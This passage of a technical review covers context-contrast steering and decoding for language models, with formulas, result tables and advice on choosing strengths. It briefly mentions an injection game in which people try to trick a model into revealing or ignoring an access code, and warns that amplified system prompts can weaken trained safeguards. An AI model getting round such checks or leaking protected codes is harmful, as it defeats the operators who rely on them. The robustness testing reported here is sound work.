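He and colleagues also compared steering with repeatedly asking the model to "make it more personalized for me" and with showing it an example of a personalised answer. Steering and repeated requests both increased personalisation fairly reliably, while the example sometimes reduced it. Steering took about twice as much computation as using the example but less than repeated requests, since each new turn adds to the text the model has to process. The researchers used GPT models to judge this comparison. In a separate check,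 GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers agreed with people's up to 68% of the time, or 77% with ties broken.

To test factual accuracy, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B multiple-choice science questions together with unhelpful contexts: "I am a middle school teacher", "Math is not real" and a long passage from *Jane Eyre*. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at α = 3. This is reassuring for multiple-choice questions, but it is weak evidence about longer explanations, where the model can add or omit facts, as it did with F = ma for the toddler.

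Coherence and variety changed little in encyclopedia entries, stories, news articles and poems, but the test only went up to α = 1. The text starts to break down when α is above 3. He et al. report that values of 4 and higher typically cause numerical problems, and their examples at 5 to 6.5 contain words run together, fragments of other languages and random text. They generally recommend keeping α between −4 and 4. The problem may not be numerical, because their formula has no plausibility constraint and unlikely tokens with large probability ratios would produce the same kind of text.

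Amplifying a description also amplifies the stereotypes that a model associates with it. He et al. asked Llama-2-7b-chat about Newton's second law with the description "I am a black person interested in science." At α = 0, the model gave an ordinary explanation. At α = 3, it illustrated the law with a police officer trying to stop the user. When the description was of a white user, the model at α = 3 objected to the racial label and then used a toy car as its example. These are single examples, but a product that amplifies user descriptions should be tested for such differences.

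Raising the strength of an instruction to treat people equally had mixed effects. In one benchmark, the model reads about a grandson and a grandfather and must say who was uncomfortable using a phone. If the text doesn't reveal this, the right answer is "unknown", and two models gave it more often as α increased. But accuracy fell when the text did reveal the answer. A greater tendency to answer "unknown" would explain both results, just as a greater tendency to refuse explains the trade-off in OffTopicEval.

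### Weaker and multiple contexts

Reversing a description also had little effect on an answer about Newton's law. At α = −3, "I am weak in STEM" produced a standard textbook explanation, with no sign that it was written for an expert. He et al. point out that the opposite of being weak in science could just as well be being talented at art.

Mildly negative values of α can help when the context contains a lot of irrelevant material. In one experiment, the model had to rewrite a new tweet in a user's style, with the user's past tweets as context. ROUGE-1, a measure of the words shared with the user's real tweet, was 0.40 without the past tweets, 0.39 with them and 0.42 at α = −0.5. At α = 0.2, it fell to 0.36. The differences are small, but they suggest that amplifying a long, unfiltered history can make personalisation worse.

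The method also extends to several descriptions with separate strengths:

score = log p(without context) + Σ γᵢ × (log p(with context i) − log p(without context))

He et al. use λ for these weights, but here the weights are measured from the prediction without context, so they are guidance scales. If every γᵢ is 1, the formula gives the correct prediction for all the contexts together, provided that they are independent given the next token. Real descriptions often overlap, and the formula then counts the shared part more than once.

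The researchers combined "I am hungry" with "I am feeling adventurous" when asking the model to recommend a place in Tokyo. With both scales at 1, the answer was mostly about food, so equal settings didn't give the descriptions equal influence. They also combined a wish to spend evenings with family with a wish to stay late at work. With both scales at 2, the answer began with a nonsensical sentence. The researchers consider the difficulty of controlling several contexts at once the method's main limitation.

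### Estimating the strength behind a finished text

The steering formula also gives a way to estimate the strength used to generate a finished text. In the four-token example, token B had a probability of 0.300 at α = 0, 0.581 at α = 1 and 0.206 at α = 2, so finding B at that position is evidence for a strength of 1 over 0 or 2. If all candidate strengths were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of each is the whole text's probability at that strength divided by the sum of the text's probabilities at all the candidate strengths.

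He et al. used this approach on tweets that express hatred indirectly, through irony or puns. They measured how strongly each tweet supported a stereotype by finding the most likely steering strength between −1 and 3. These estimates agreed better with ratings from three experts than GPT-3.5's ratings did.

They also fixed the strength at −0.5 and looked for the implied message that made each tweet most likely. The table shows how often human readers, a language model asked directly, and this method each chose the right message.

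| Target of the tweets | Possible messages | Steering formula | Language model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82% | 50% | 88% |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

The method did much better than the direct question for one group, somewhat better for another and about the same for the third. Each group had only 50 to 70 tweets, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

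An estimate can also go wrong when the text differs from both contexts in some other way. On a scale from beginner to expert, a text written for a toddler was placed further from the beginner end than texts written for older learners. He and colleagues attribute this to its playful style, which was far from the style that either description produced. They recommend reading sample texts from each context before trusting the estimates.

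### Does the gain hold up in other tests?

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow a system prompt when other parts of the conversation distract from or contradict it. Their contrast context was usually the conversation without the system prompt. They used a plausibility constraint with a threshold of 0.1 and tried strengths from 0 to 1.

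They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and on a version they had trained further to follow system prompts, first on example conversations and then with DPO. The distraction test fills the conversation with examples of an unrelated task. In the injection game, people try to trick the model into revealing or ignoring an access code. The handwritten requests either fit the system prompt or conflict with it. All figures are percentages of tests passed.

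| Test | Original, α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Trained further, α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 63.3 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Formatting rules | 66.6 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Injection game | 55.4 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Handwritten requests | 51.9 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

The gains on distraction and formatting are well outside the margin of error, and a strength of only 0.2 was enough for most of them. The changes on the 239 handwritten requests are not, because the sample is so small. On a fifth test, in which users press the model to break its rules, the original model passed 62.3%, and two contrast contexts each changed this by less than two points.

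The formatting gain at α = 1 was 8.5 points, the same as Dong and colleagues found independently with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a similar adaptation of IFEval. Their other four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so a different model may not gain as much.

Steering added little to the further-trained model. On all five tests, that model did better without steering than the original model did at any steering strength tested. Anyone who can train the model and has suitable examples may therefore have little reason to use steering, which runs the model twice for every token.

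Kim and colleagues tested another version on Multifaceted Bench, contrasting the model's predictions under the system prompt with those under a neutral placeholder. They limited each choice to the ten most likely tokens under the system prompt. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the contrast alone raised the average rating from 3.25 to 3.68, and generation took 2.02 times as long.

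A simpler change also helped: enclosing the system prompt in asterisks, to set it apart from the rest of the text, raised the average to 3.56 without extra computation. That increase was almost three quarters of the gain from steering. On the researchers' version of IFEval, however, the asterisks lowered the same model's accuracy from 31.5% to 28.4%. Kim and colleagues didn't report results for the contrast alone on that benchmark, but OPAD, a related method that compares predictions with and without the instructions, raised accuracy to 37.7%.

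### The first tests with chat prompts

Sanchez and colleagues had already contrasted a custom system prompt with the default one in 2023. They used GPT4All-J, an early open chat model whose default prompt asked for "an appropriate response." To make the custom prompt, they replaced a word or phrase to ask for something else, such as a sad response, and kept the rest nearly the same. Volunteers then compared an ordinary answer with a steered one without knowing which was which.

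At α = 2, people judged that the steered answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. They judged it more relevant to the user's request in 52%, and relevance began to suffer only at α = 3. The study collected 611 votes across six settings, about 100 for each, so the margin of error around the 75% is roughly 8 points. The preference is clear, but there are too few votes to determine exactly which strength is best.

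Their experiments without a system prompt had less consistent results. On nine sets of short questions and sentence completions, they used α = 0.5 and a contrast context that left out nearly the whole prompt. LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but all four LLaMA models lost 1.3 to 3.3 points on three of the other tests, including one of general knowledge.

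Since steering doubles the computation, Sanchez and colleagues also compared it with using a model twice as large. They found no significant difference on five of the nine tests, while steering did better on two and the larger model did better on two. They conclude that steering can generally match a model of twice the size, but finding no significant difference is weak support for that. Steering does need less memory for the weights.

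A small code model solved 11.0% of programming problems on the first attempt without steering, 11.8% at α = 0.1 and 8.6% at α = 1. With 100 attempts per problem, even the mildest steering reduced the share solved from 22.0% to 20.1%. Steering made the attempts more alike, so they were less likely to include an unusual solution. On mathematics problems with written reasoning, strong steering produced more answers in the required format but fewer correct ones.

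### Choosing a fixed strength

The published settings are easier to compare once we convert them all to α. The last column gives the best of the tested values.

| Task | Source | Tested α | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a user's tweets | He and colleagues | −1 to 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Writing code, first attempt | Sanchez and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0.1 for the smallest model |
| Formatting, Llama-3.1-8B | Mu and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0.9, but nearly flat from 0.2 |
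| Formatting, five models | Dong and colleagues | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Varied system prompts, top ten tokens only | Kim and colleagues | up to 3 | 2 |
| Tone of a chatbot | Sanchez and colleagues | 0 to 5 | 2 |

Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. They suggest considering how much the requested behaviour conflicts with being a helpful, capable and neutral assistant. For example, getting sums wrong conflicts with that role, but writing short paragraphs hardly does. The best results in the PromptCD experiments also fall in this range, at the equivalent of α = 1. Amulet did best at strengths of 4 to 5, but a reward model scored its answers, and no other result here supports starting that high.

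The evidence for starting with a low strength is better than the evidence for the rule about conflict. Making a chatbot sound sad or enthusiastic conflicts little with its training, yet GPT4All-J did best at a strength of 2. That older model often ignored its system prompt, so the best strength probably depends on how well the model already follows instructions as well as on what the prompt asks for.

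A practical way to choose the strength is to test it on two sets of requests, one where the behaviour should appear and one where it shouldn't. For a chatbot with a restricted subject, these would be off-topic and legitimate questions. For a persona, the second set could contain factual questions that the persona should still answer correctly. The tester can start at 0.5, or at 0.2 for formatting, and raise the strength in small steps until the loss on the second set exceeds the gain on the first, with both weighted by how common such requests will be.

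If a strength of 1 isn't enough, the prompts are worth improving before trying a higher value. A more detailed system prompt takes less compute than steering, and an opposite contrast prompt may preserve legitimate behaviour better than the default one. The plausibility constraint also makes higher values safer, which may be one reason Kim and colleagues could use a strength of 2. Amplifying a system prompt can weaken the safeguards a model learned in training, so safety tests should use the same prompts and strength as the finished product.

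## Keeping answers to a supplied document, and varying the strength by token

Many applications give the model a document along with the question, such as a search result or a company's current price list. The model may still answer from what it learned in training, even if the document is more recent. Context contrast can make the model rely more on the document. The steering context is the question with the document, and the contrast context is the question alone, so the subtraction favours whatever the document made more likely.

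Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, called this context-aware decoding (CAD). It uses the α formula, s + α(s − c), where s and c are a token's log-probabilities with and without the document.

In one example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many times Argentina has won. LLaMA, an early open model, answered "Two", which was correct before 2022. Amplifying the document's effect can make "Three" more likely than "Two".

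Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for news summaries and α = 1 for documents that contradict the model's memory. NQ-Swap tests such contradictions by taking questions from Natural Questions, replacing the answer in each document with a different one, and counting the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement 9.6% of the time with ordinary prompting and 37.7% with CAD. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which was trained on instructions and on the original questions, gained less from CAD. It rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered documents.

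### Why one fixed strength fails

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, analyse the problem using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. Let L₁ be the log-odds of the right token over a wrong one with the document, and L₀ the same quantity without it. After steering, the log-odds are

L₁ + α(L₁ − L₀)

and the right token is ahead if this is positive. If the document is right and memory is wrong, L₁ is normally higher than L₀, so raising α helps. If the document is wrong and memory is right, L₁ is lower than L₀, and raising α makes the error more likely. If both are right, steering has nothing to correct. But L₁ can still be smaller than L₀, and then a large enough α turns a correct choice into a wrong one.

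To test what happens when a document agrees with the model's memory, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, wrote Llama-3-70B's own answers into the documents. The model gave the expected answer 88.2% of the time with ordinary prompting and 64.0% with CAD at α = 1. CAD also reordered the top 20 tokens about as much when the two agreed as when they conflicted.

Jiang and colleagues found that strong steering damaged answers differently in each model. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B correctly wrote "Sudan" but then copied a sentence from the document. The scoring required an exact match, so this answer counted as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website text. A plausibility constraint, which the CAD formula lacks, would probably have removed some of Mistral's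 output, but it wouldn't prevent early stopping if the end-of-answer token was already fairly likely.

To test the effect of wrong documents, the researchers selected facts that each model knew and supplied documents with a false answer. With these documents, ordinary prompting gave the true answer in only 1% to 5% of cases, and CAD in less than 1%. For example, all four models answered "Paris" for the capital of France when they had no document, but "Lyon" when a document said so, even without steering.

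In NQ-Swap, the false answer in the document is the correct response, while in this last test it is an error. A decoding rule that uses only the two predictions has no information about which behaviour the user wants. When summarising a contract, the model should follow the document even if it is surprising. When answering a general question from web pages, it may be better for the model to keep a well-known fact that the pages contradict. We can't use either benchmark score to judge a rule until we have decided which source to trust.

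### Steering only where the model is uncertain

The earliest of these adaptive rules predates CAD. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They noticed that models were less certain at the start of an unsupported claim. With BART, a summarisation model, the average entropy was 3.1 at the first unsupported token and 2.4 at supported ones. Their rule, conditional PMI decoding, therefore subtracts only when the entropy H of the prediction with the document reaches a threshold τ:

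score = log p(with document) − λ × log p(without document) if H ≥ τ

score = log p(with document) otherwise

The subtracted prediction came from a separate language model trained on the same articles and summaries, so the method also contains some model contrast.

Subtracting at every token lowered the ROUGE-L overlap score by about 3%, while the conditional rule lowered it by about 1%. The evidence that summaries became more factual is weak. For an older type of model, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 while another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Both changes were even smaller with BART. The researchers trust the first measure more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of summary.

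Entropy also doesn't detect every error. A model that confidently repeats an outdated fact has low entropy, so the rule doesn't change the answer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also use an entropy threshold to choose which tokens to steer, but they steer with an alignment reward instead of a context contrast. They train a second model to predict how highly a reward model will score the finished answer, then multiply each candidate token's probability by exp(β × predicted score). Steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best balance between reward and computation. Steering 20% was sometimes enough for Qwen3 base models to match their fully post-trained versions. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position in the answer or by attention patterns.

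An entropy threshold could also save computation in context contrast, although the result doesn't show that it needs so few tokens. Calculating the entropy requires only the run with the document, so the software could postpone the other run until the entropy reaches the threshold, then process all the skipped tokens in one pass.

### Scaling with the disagreement

AdaCAD sets the strength at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two predictions. If P is the prediction with the document, Q the one without it and M their average, then

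α = JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, this ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no tokens in common. The table compares it with a fixed strength of 1, using invented probabilities. In the first case, the document contradicts the model's memory about Argentina. In the second, the answer so far is "Greenland", and both predictions make "shark" the most likely next token.

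| Case | Next token | With document | Without document | Fixed, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | "Two" | 50% | 90% | 6% | 39% |
| | "Three" | 45% | 5% | 93% | 57% |
| | another token | 5% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Agreement | "shark" | 80% | 97% | 28% | 78% |
| | end of answer | 18% | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| | another token | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

AdaCAD's strength is 0.17 in the first case, enough to change "Two" to "Three", and 0.06 in the second, too little to cut off "shark". The fixed strength also corrects the first answer, but it cuts off "shark" in the second because the model is nine times as likely to end the answer there with the document as without it. The plausibility constraint wouldn't prevent this, since the 18% probability of ending the answer is well above a tenth of the 80% for "shark".

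Any fixed strength between about 0.04 and 0.62 would also get both tokens right. But if the document raised "Three" only to 20%, leaving "Two" at 75%, correcting the answer would take a strength of at least 0.84, which would get the shark token wrong. AdaCAD's strength would fall to 0.04, because the two predictions would be more alike. AdaCAD therefore makes its weakest corrections when the model is ignoring the document, even though stronger ones are needed then.

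The results are consistent with this. On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-70B, ordinary prompting scored 51.6%, AdaCAD 62.8% and CAD 79.6%. On the documents that agreed with the model, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, close to ordinary prompting's 88.2%. Across six question sets and four raw language models, AdaCAD gained an average of 2.4 points over ordinary prompting, and about nine tenths of that came from NQ-Swap. In chat versions of these models or their close relatives, the average gain was only 0.7 points.

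AdaCAD helped more with topic-focused summaries of meetings and interviews. A measure of consistency with the source rose from 76.7 to 85.1 for Llama-3-70B and from 78.6 to 81.2 for its chat version. For summaries, Wang and colleagues kept the strength at 0.3 or higher, because a summary's first few words are generic and the divergence there is low.

### Increasing the strength as the answer gets longer

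Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, worked with models that describe images. As a description gets longer, the predictions with and without the image become more alike, and the model names more objects that aren't there. Their method, M3ID, assumes that the image's influence fades exponentially and increases the strength to compensate:

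α = e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the position in the answer and λ is the assumed rate of fading. With λ = 0.02, the strength is about 1 after 35 tokens and 6.4 after 100. The strength has no upper limit, so M3ID switches the correction off whenever the top token's probability reaches a set threshold. This keeps the correction from changing words that are obvious from the text so far, such as "butter" after "peanut".

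M3ID reduced the share of invented objects in LLaVA-13B's descriptions by 25%, although such gains don't always come from better use of the image. The assumption about fading is also questionable. As Favero and colleagues acknowledge, the predictions may become more alike because the description already contains most of what the image shows. Descriptions also tend to mention the most obvious objects first, so later ones may simply be harder to identify.

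### Newer rules from 2025 and 2026

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, take the model's confidence into account as well as the disagreement. They mix the two predictions with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × log p(with document) + (1 − w) × log p(without document)

They report large gains. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 47.8% to 79.2%, and it also improved on most ordinary question sets. But the printed formula is hard to reconcile with these results. Simplified, and with the paper's settings, the weight is

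w = σ(5 log m − D − G)

where m is the lead of the document's top token over the second, D is a measure of disagreement and G is the drop in entropy caused by the document. The paper's text says that more disagreement should raise w, but in this formula it lowers w. If the document makes the model more certain, w can't exceed 0.5.

A mixture also can't make "Three" more likely than "Two" if both original predictions favour "Two". Jiang and colleagues classify CoCoA as a method that amplifies the document's effect, with an extra term added to the weight. The software therefore probably uses a different rule from the printed one.

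In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CoCoA did worse on average than ordinary prompting with all four models. Llama-3-8B, for instance, fell from 35.4% to 23.5%. Software settings may explain part of the discrepancy. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) found that the released CoCoA code prevents the model from ending its answer within the first few tokens. Removing this restriction raised Ministral-3-8B's score on one set of questions from 22.2% to 63.2%.

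Jiang and colleagues propose a rule that can move in either direction. Its strength is the JSD, as in AdaCAD, but with a sign:

α = +JSD if the top token is more likely with the document than without it

α = −JSD otherwise

A negative strength moves the prediction back towards the model's memory. When the document was false and memory was correct, this raised the share of true answers from 1–5% to 16–33%. But when the document was right and memory was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points in three of the four models. Averaged over all the benchmarks, Llama-3-8B gained 5.2 points over ordinary prompting and the other three models hardly changed.

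Confidence is an unreliable guide to which source is right. In the Argentina example, the model gives "Two" a probability of 90% without the document and only 50% with it. The rule would therefore favor the model's memory over the document and lower "Three" from 45% to 34%.

Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, mostly avoids contrast. At each token it takes the first option that applies:

1. If the JSD is at most 0.3 and the top token without the document leads the second by at least 30 percentage points, ignore the document (α = −1).
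2. If the top token with the document leads by at least 5 points, use ordinary prompting (α = 0).
3. Otherwise, apply a contrastive rule such as CoCoA.

The third option handled only 1% to 2% of tokens. Replacing it with ordinary prompting changed the scores on four sets of 100 questions by at most one point. Any gain from NWCAD therefore comes almost entirely from choosing between the two original predictions.

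Even that gain depends on how the answers are scored. On unaltered Natural Questions, NWCAD raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 35.2% to 48.6%. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the same answers were correct in meaning, the score rose only from 79.2% to 79.8%, so most of the improvement apparently came from changes in the answers' form. On NQ-Swap, the judged score rose from 62.2% to 67.0%, so the method had some effect on content.

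Other recent rules use better evidence of conflict. *FIDES* (2026) also uses changes in the network's internal activations, which requires access to more than the output probabilities. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether a question involves a conflict and uses ordinary greedy decoding if it doesn't. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) takes into account the search system's confidence in the document it found. This last idea is promising because it adds evidence about the document itself, which the model's two predictions may not contain.

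### Do recent models still need it?

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It covers four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, and answers earned credit for following them. The other passages were unaltered. Scores combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions and word overlap with the reference answer. The strict prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage.

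| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| NWCAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Strict prompt with CAD | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

These models still fail to follow many contradicting passages. CAD still raises their score by 7.8 points on those passages but lowers it by 2.1 on ordinary ones, so it improves the average score only if more than about a fifth of the questions come with contradicting passages. AdaCAD avoids the loss but keeps less than half of the gain.

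Accept-or-Repair first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if the answer's words appear together in the passage. If they don't, it generates a replacement with CAD. If that also fails the check, it generates another by contrasting the model's predictions with those it makes when told to ignore the passage. It also samples an answer without the passage and rejects any replacement that repeats that answer when the passage favours a different one.

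In one example, a passage mentions a basketball team's "two longest winning streaks" and gives the longest as 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111, but CAD changed the answer to "two". Accept-or-Repair kept 111 because the number is in the passage.

The check also finds memorised answers better than the model's confidence does. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the original answer in the document with a different one, the check selected 99.5% of the initial answers that repeated the original. Selecting the same number of answers by low probability found about 55% of them. This is further evidence against rules that depend on uncertainty alone.

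When the researchers generated replacements with the strict prompt instead of contrast, the average over both groups fell from 74.9 to 71.9. Ordinary sampling scored 67.5, so the check and the strict prompt account for about 60% of the total gain, and contrast accounts for the rest. The word-matching check suits short answers copied from a passage, but a long answer that paraphrases its source would need a different test.

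Larger models didn't consistently benefit from CAD. Averaged over both groups of passages, Qwen3-32B rose from 72.3 to 74.4 with CAD, but it reached 74.2 with the strict prompt alone. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 68.9 with CAD and reached 73.4 with the strict prompt. OLMo-2-13B fell from 68.6 to 60.1 with CAD. So for short answers, it makes sense to start with a strict prompt, check each answer against the passage, and use contrast only for answers that fail the check.

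Evidence about how contrast works on the strongest current models is missing. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons about a conflict before answering might handle it differently. Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only with ordinary prompting, because the service doesn't return the token probabilities that contrast needs. Both models sometimes abandoned a correct answer after reading a passage with a plausible but wrong detail. The test used only questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

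## Checking answer quality and what caused a change

Steering can strengthen the intended behaviour while damaging the answers. A score for the behaviour doesn't measure that damage, so a test needs a separate check for each way answers can get worse.

| Problem | Sign | Measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or garbled tokens | words run together, scraps of other languages | perplexity under a second model | unusual but good wording also scores badly |
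| Repetition | the same phrase again and again | share of word sequences that occur more than once | lists and poems repeat on purpose |
| Caricature | every sentence mentions the trait | blind human ratings of how believable the persona is | ratings of persona strength alone may rise |
| Broken format | missing fields, code that doesn't run | a program that checks the rules | garbled text can satisfy some rules |
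| Lost accuracy | missing or wrong facts | questions with known answers | multiple choice can miss errors in long answers |
| Unwanted refusal | the model declines a legitimate request | acceptance rate on legitimate requests | a combined safety score can hide a fall |
| Less variety | several answers to one request are nearly the same | distinct word pairs across samples | garbled text counts as varied |

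Garbled tokens usually mean that the plausibility constraint is missing or α is very high, since steering can multiply tiny probabilities by large factors. The other problems can appear in fluent text. When Dong and colleagues raised α, for example, their models accepted fewer legitimate requests and made more mistakes when playing a strong student.

### Where automatic measures mislead

Perplexity measures how well a second model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but a low value doesn't prove a text is good, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) gives an example with a different kind of guidance, which pushes text towards a formal pattern such as valid JSON. Raising the guidance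 scale from 1 to 2.5 lowered perplexity from 73.6 to 60.0, but a separate fluency score also fell, from 39.4 to 35.8.

A program that checks formatting can also pass damaged text, because text can follow a formatting rule and still be badly written. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. In a test that asked for text without commas, the guided model's success rate rose from 80% to 99% when it filled 16 blanks at a time instead of one, but the text became less fluent.

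Measuring variety requires several samples per request. Sanchez and colleagues found many programming problems that a model occasionally solved without guidance but never solved with it. The average success rate of a single attempt can still rise if the model becomes more reliable on easier problems. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a similar trade-off in diffusion models, where a guidance scale above 1 improved quality scores and reduced diversity.

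Many papers use a language model to judge open-ended answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily superficial features sway such judges. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. Another model rewrote each pair, adding a feature such as length to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The researchers kept only pairs for which a strong model still agreed with the human choice. The table gives the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting. The last column is for a reward model.

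| Feature added to the worse answer | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 20.4 |
| Confident wording | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Emotional tone | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Steering towards an enthusiastic or expert persona may add these features, so a judge could rate the answers as better when their content is worse. The percentages probably include some ordinary inconsistency, because across all twelve features in the benchmark, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

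Personas are especially difficult to judge automatically. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether models could identify the speaker in passages from novels, scripts and transcripts, and concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to judge role-play. A simple way to check a judge is to mix a few deliberate parodies of the persona in with ordinary answers. If the judge gives the parodies the highest scores, it can't detect caricature, and people should rate the answers instead. Asking about persona, correctness and usefulness in separate questions also helps, as does comparing answers of similar length.

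### A gain from saying "yes" more often

Contrasting predictions may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the one that motivated the contrast. The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about images, which often mention objects that aren't there. Several methods try to correct this by subtracting the model's prediction for a worse input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the photo, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the photo that seem least relevant.

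*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested these methods on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of the questions. The table shows results for the open image-language model LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding. COCO and GQA are collections of photos, and the adversarial questions are harder.

| Questions | Measure | Ordinary decoding | VCD | SID |
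|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| | "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial | accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| | "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made "yes" more common on both question sets. This improved accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had answered "no" too often, and reduced it on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. The answers shifted towards "yes" because of the contrast inputs. With the noisy photo alone, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, so subtracting that prediction made "yes" more likely.

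The researchers then tried two tricks that add no information about the photo. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the COCO questions, the tricks raised accuracy from 87.1% to 87.6% and 89.6%, respectively. With the larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B, they reached 90.2% and 90.0%, both above VCD's 89.2%.

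A second explanation applies when the software samples its answers. In one example, the model was asked whether a photo showed a phone, which it didn't, and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would get this wrong about one time in eleven. A plausibility constraint with a threshold of 0.1 removes "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The sampler then always answers "no", as greedy decoding would.

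To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without any contrast and compared it with unrestricted sampling, using three models and three sets of GQA questions. Averaged over these nine comparisons, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gains to the constraint. That claim is slightly too strong for VCD, which beat the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in three of them. The rest of VCD's gain could come from the shift towards "yes" or from further sharpening.

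The choice of baseline matters more than any of these differences. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 75.1% with ordinary sampling, 76.4% with VCD and sampling, and 80.9% with greedy decoding and no contrast, so VCD would look useful if it were compared only with ordinary sampling.

With greedy decoding, contrast also did worse on tests where a shift towards "yes" couldn't help. VCD raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4% and lowered the score on MME, a broader test of perception, from 1475 to 1390.

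### The constraint without the contrast in longer answers

A model has far more choices when writing a caption than when answering "yes" or "no", so the constraint might matter less for captions. In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this with three image-language models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Each model described 500 photos in detail. All conditions except greedy decoding sampled at a temperature of 1, the contrast used α = 1, and the constraint used a threshold of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the photo, so lower is better.

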